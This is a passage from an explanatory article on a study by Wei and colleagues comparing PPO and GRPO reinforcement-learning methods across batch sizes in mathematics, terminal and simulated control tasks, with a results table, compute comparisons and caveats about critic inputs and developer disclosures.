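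Wei and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 1,200 training runs, of which 96 used language models. The rest used small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. PPO and GRPO trained on the same number of responses per batch and used the same policy objective, but PPO sampled one response per prompt while GRPO sampled groups of up to 16. Wei and colleagues counted a method as ahead only if its lead exceeded twice the standard error.

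The language-model experiments used mathematics problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and computer terminal tasks of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The policies had 3 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives average test scores. A lower $\alpha$ means PPO relied more on its critic.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
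| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

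In mathematics, PPO led with small batches, but as batches grew, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied heavily on the critic and matched the other two. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by nearly 6 points at a batch size of 512, and GRPO matched it only at 2,048. The control tasks followed the same pattern. On the pendulum with $\alpha=0.1$, GRPO led at every batch size for 5-step episodes, at 256 or more episodes per batch for 25-step episodes, and only at 65,536 for 200-step episodes. On the longest cheetah task, PPO with less reliance on the critic still led at the largest batch size tested.

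In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, did practically as well as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$. The critic's benefit there evidently came more from providing a baseline that changes during the episode than from replacing real results with predictions. GRPO's baseline, by contrast, is fixed for the whole response.

The results favour the critic when computing time is short. In the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 scored about the same as GRPO with batches of 512, but used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the critic before PPO began took about 50 more GPU-hours, which still left PPO's total at less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO's score with 18% to 29% less computation.

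The terminal results come from one training run per setting. In mathematics, the critic's input included the correct answer and a solution, and in the terminal tasks it included the hidden tests used for grading. A standard critic doesn't receive this information. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues also trained a critic without it and found almost no difference in the policy's accuracy. They report no such check for the terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest. They tested the theory by measuring gradient directions, but only in the control tasks.

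OpenAI might have got nearly the same results in its early papers without a critic, if instruction following behaves like the mathematics tasks in the study. In those tasks, PPO with moderate reliance on the critic was 0.8 points ahead at a batch size of 256 and level at 1,024. InstructGPT used batches of 512 responses of up to about 1,000 tokens. The conclusion is still a guess, because the models, tasks and rewards differ.

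### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek published GRPO and used it to train DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 open reasoning model. Wei and colleagues report that the open-source community then largely abandoned critics, saying that they used too much memory, complicated training and gave unreliable value estimates. Interest in critics later revived with methods such as VAPO.

This evidence comes from published methods and open models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used critics to train their strongest models in 2026. One could infer that companies with enough hardware for very large batches gain little from a critic, or equally that a critic is worth using when an agent works for hours and each attempt takes a lot of compute. Both inferences extrapolate from experiments on models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.
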